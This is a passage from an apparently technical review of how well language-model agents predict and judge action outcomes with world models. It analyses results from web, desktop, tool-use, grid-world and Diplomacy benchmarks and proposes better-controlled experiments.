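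The next-state scores depend heavily on the details of the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% in Mei and colleagues' test but close to chance in Chae and colleagues' version, although both used WebArena and offered a wrong answer selected for its similarity to the right one. Mei and colleagues left out the first and last steps of each run and asked the models to reason before answering, which may account for some of the difference.

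The progress test used only real states. In the full agent, the judge reads states the predictor has written, and its accuracy on those could be lower. Choosing from many candidates is also harder than choosing between two. If its errors were independent, a judge that was right on 87% of pairs would rank the best of ten candidates above the other nine only 28% of the time.

On 87 desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 31.2% of the time with WebDreamer's method and 38.5% with R-WoM, which gives tutorials to both the predictor and the judge. R-WoM also ranks candidates against each other instead of scoring each one separately, so the gain can't be attributed to a single component. Hand-picked tutorials raised success further, but they serve as an oracle for the retrieval step and don't give the agent the real outcomes of its actions.

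*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests the predictor alone. Seven models were given the exact current state of a software environment and the code of the tool the agent was about to use, so they had no hidden information to guess. When the action changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 97% of the time. When it changed one or two items, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the complete new state correctly only 22% of the time, and with seven to twelve changes, only 4%.

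DeepSeek-V3.2 was much better at predicting the tool's return message, getting 80% right for actions that changed one or two items. So for at least 58% of those actions, the message was right but the state was wrong. A judge that read only the message would miss the error, which would carry over into the next prediction.

How accurate a judge must be depends on how the agent uses it. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) compared tree search and repeated correction with re-ranking, in which the judge picks the best of several proposed answers. Tree search and repeated correction needed a judge that was right at least 90% of the time to improve much on re-ranking. One likely reason is that they rely on more judgements. If a search needs five correct judgements in a row and errors are independent, a judge with 90% accuracy will get all five right 59% of the time, compared with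 33% for a judge with 80% accuracy.

An experimenter could also replace the judge with an oracle, but the benchmark's success check usually needs a real final state and cannot score a description of a predicted page. Running the candidate actions and checking the real results corrects the predictor and the judge together, like applying the true reward function to the real state. The experimenter could correct only the judge by having a person score the predicted descriptions. The success check alone is also of little use for an action in the middle of a task, because none of the candidates has finished the task. The experimenter would have to estimate true values from repeated runs, as with the earlier agents.

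### Complete runs in a real or imagined environment

Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, compare predicted and real outcomes over whole tasks. Their agent imagines up to 16 complete runs, scores them and carries out the best one in the real environment. The predictor can look up facts in the real environment before each prediction but cannot change anything there. The comparison runs, which they treat as an upper bound, use real execution throughout. The tasks come from customer service (τ-bench), everyday apps (AppWorld) and office work (OfficeBench).

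| Model and benchmark | One run, imagined | One run, real | Best of 16, imagined | Best of 16, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 52.4% | 64.0% | 78.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 52.3% | 72.0% | 65.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 44.3% | 47.7% | 52.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5, τ-bench | 64.0% | 67.7% | 78.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5, AppWorld | 24.6% | 33.2% | 45.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5, OfficeBench | 46.7% | 52.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |

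With a single run, the judge has no choice to make, so the gap of up to 20 points comes from planning on predicted outcomes instead of real ones. With 16 runs, the gap is wider in five of the six rows, which may mean that wrong predictions also make the judge's selections worse. But Li and colleagues do not say how they selected the best of the real runs. If they used the benchmark's success check, the scores in the real column reflect perfect selection as well as perfect predictions.

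They also tested Qwen3.5's predictions one step at a time, adding the real outcome to the history after each step so that errors could not build up. The predictions were right 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench and 41.1% on AppWorld. The gap at 16 runs was 8 points on OfficeBench and 36 on AppWorld, as one would expect if prediction errors were responsible, though this compares only two benchmarks.

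### Agents that rarely use a perfect simulator

So far, the experimenter or the agent's design has decided when the agent sees an outcome. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the agent. It gave nine models, all able to process both images and text, a simulator that exactly cloned the environment. The agents crossed a frozen lake without falling into holes, looked for objects in a 3D building, controlled a robot arm and played Sokoban. Each model played 684 episodes without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with instructions to use it before every action.

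| Model | Success without simulator | Optional | Required | Episodes using it when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
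| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 30% of episodes. Access to the simulator raised scores only for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, by 1 or 2 points, and requiring its use lowered every model's score. Qian and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to decide when to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. GPT-4o labelled the reasons for each success and failure, and the failures often involved repeated actions or endless replanning.

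The low usage is clear, but the harm has a simpler possible explanation. Each episode lasted at most 15 turns, and a simulated turn counted as one of them. Subtracting simulator calls from total turns shows how little real acting was left in the navigation task:

| Model | Real turns, no simulator | Real turns, required | Success, no simulator | Success, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9 | 0.7 | 26% | 5% |
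| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 5.5 | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0 | 1.3 | 66% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 74% | 58% |

An agent with about one real turn will usually fail even if it understands the simulator well. GPT-5 needed few turns on the frozen lake, and its success rate there rose from 77% without the simulator to 91% when it had to use the simulator. Qian and colleagues also found that episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but the turn limit could explain this too, as could agents calling the simulator more in harder episodes.

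The instructions also gave the agents reason to doubt the simulator, describing it as "predictive, not authoritative" although it was exact. An agent that trusted its own judgement over the simulator was partly following its instructions.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only one of 300 navigation episodes, yet the results of 93 episodes changed, with 46 improving and 47 getting worse. The longer prompt or ordinary variation between runs must explain nearly all of these changes, so counting episodes where the simulator "helped" or "hurt" overstates its effect in both directions.

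A better-controlled version would automatically show the agent the real outcomes of a fixed set of candidate actions, without using up turns, and tell it that the outcomes are exact. If the agent then chose well, its main weakness would be deciding whether to consult the outcomes, but if it still chose badly, the judge would be the likely cause. The newest of the nine models, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so the usage rates may not apply to current agents.

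### Diplomacy plans replayed in the real game

In Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and the game carries out all the orders at once. Predicting the next board therefore requires applying the rules and guessing what six other players will do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the game's rules engine to separate these two problems.

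They measured how often a language model predicted the entire next board correctly. By combining several of their tests, we can fill in a two-by-two table:

| Other players' orders | Rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Learned | 22.9% | 11.9% |
| Predicted | True | 23.4% | 17.1% |
| True | Learned | 65.1% | 40.5% |
| True | True | 100% | 100% |

The last row is 100% because the study kept only games that the engine reproduced exactly. For Qwen3-8B, correcting the rules alone adds half a point, while correcting them after supplying the true orders adds 35 points. The interaction is 34 points for Qwen3-8B and 54 for GPT-6-Sol. Some of the interaction comes from the strict scoring, since a single wrong order usually makes the whole board wrong. The Qwen3-8B figures come from two versions of the model, fine-tuned in the same way for different outputs.

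Ni and colleagues then tested complete plans. DipNet, a network trained to imitate human players, planned for the agent and also controlled the six opponents. The language model only predicted the results of their orders. DipNet played ten phases on the boards the language model predicted, and the researchers then replayed the agent's orders in the engine, where the opponents could respond to the real board. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres, the key territories, as it had at the start.

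| Predictor | Own orders only: in the model | Own orders only: replayed | All orders: in the model | All orders: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the engine. When the language model received only the agent's orders, plans did far better in the imagined game than when replayed. Supplying all the orders removed that overestimate and improved the replayed plans by 8 to 10 points for the two fine-tuned Qwen models. The prompted GPT-6 models gained little or nothing. GPT-6-Luna often produced an invalid board, which ended the imagined game as a failure.

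The opponents were deterministic, so a perfect predictor would have reproduced the real game and reached 65%, and the shortfall comes from prediction errors. But the replay also kept the agent from changing its orders when the real board differed from the imagined one. The same errors would probably cause a smaller shortfall if the agent checked the board after every phase.

In another test, the agent did check the real board. At each movement phase it considered up to ten sets of orders, and a fixed formula, based mainly on supply centres, chose the set with the best predicted board. When Qwen3-1.7B, trained on more data, also received the opponents' actual orders, the agent did nearly as well as it did with the engine. Without those orders, it gained almost nothing from more candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain from its choice kept rising, but the real gain did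 not.

One reason is that the predictions may be based on different opponent orders for different candidates. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that left the true next board the same. Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board in 60% of these cases when given only the agent's orders, and in 29% when given everyone's orders. Generating the opponents' orders once and reusing them for every candidate might reduce this error, just as shared random numbers make two agents easier to compare.

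These gains are an upper limit for play against people, because a human opponent's secret orders may be impossible to predict, whereas DipNet's are predictable in principle.

### When one network fills several roles

The Diplomacy results were easier to interpret because DipNet and the fixed scoring formula left the language model with only one task. In the agents of Mei and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, the same language model proposes, predicts and judges. If it has wrongly learned that clicking "Return" cancels an order, it may propose that action, predict that it will work and give the prediction a high score. Giving it the real page corrects the prediction but not the underlying error, and the model may still interpret the page to fit that error when judging it. Qian and colleagues report that agents often discounted the simulator's output.

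Real outcomes can also come in a format that the judge handles less well than the predictions. Chae and colleagues' predictor writes a short description of what changed on the page, but the real page is a long list of elements. Suppose a judge picks the right action 60% of the time from predicted descriptions and 62% from raw real pages. An experimenter might conclude that the predictions were nearly good enough. But if the judge reached 78% with real outcomes described in the usual short form, the test with raw pages understated the benefit of real outcomes by 16 points. This is substitution-induced shift caused by a change of format rather than an unfamiliar hidden state.

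Chae and colleagues already have a tool that would avoid this problem. To train their predictor, they list the elements added, changed or removed between two consecutive pages and have a language model describe the differences. Describing each real outcome the same way before the judge reads it would keep the format constant, much as experimenters encode real images for a goal-image planner. The description could still omit an important detail, so a second condition in which the judge reads the raw page would also be useful.

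Some agents have no obvious place to insert a real outcome. R-WoM writes several imagined steps in one continuous chain of reasoning, so an experimenter would have to interrupt the model after each predicted state to swap in the real one. The interruptions could change how the model reasons. A control that interrupts the model but returns its own prediction to it would measure that effect.

Retraining the predictor does not separate the roles either when an agent uses one shared network, because any improvement may come from better proposals rather than better predictions. Ni and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy to play Diplomacy from 1,000 real games, and it succeeded 47.5% of the time. The same training starting from the weights of their best predictor raised the success rate to 59.5%. The policy used no predictions during play, so learning to predict had improved its proposals directly.
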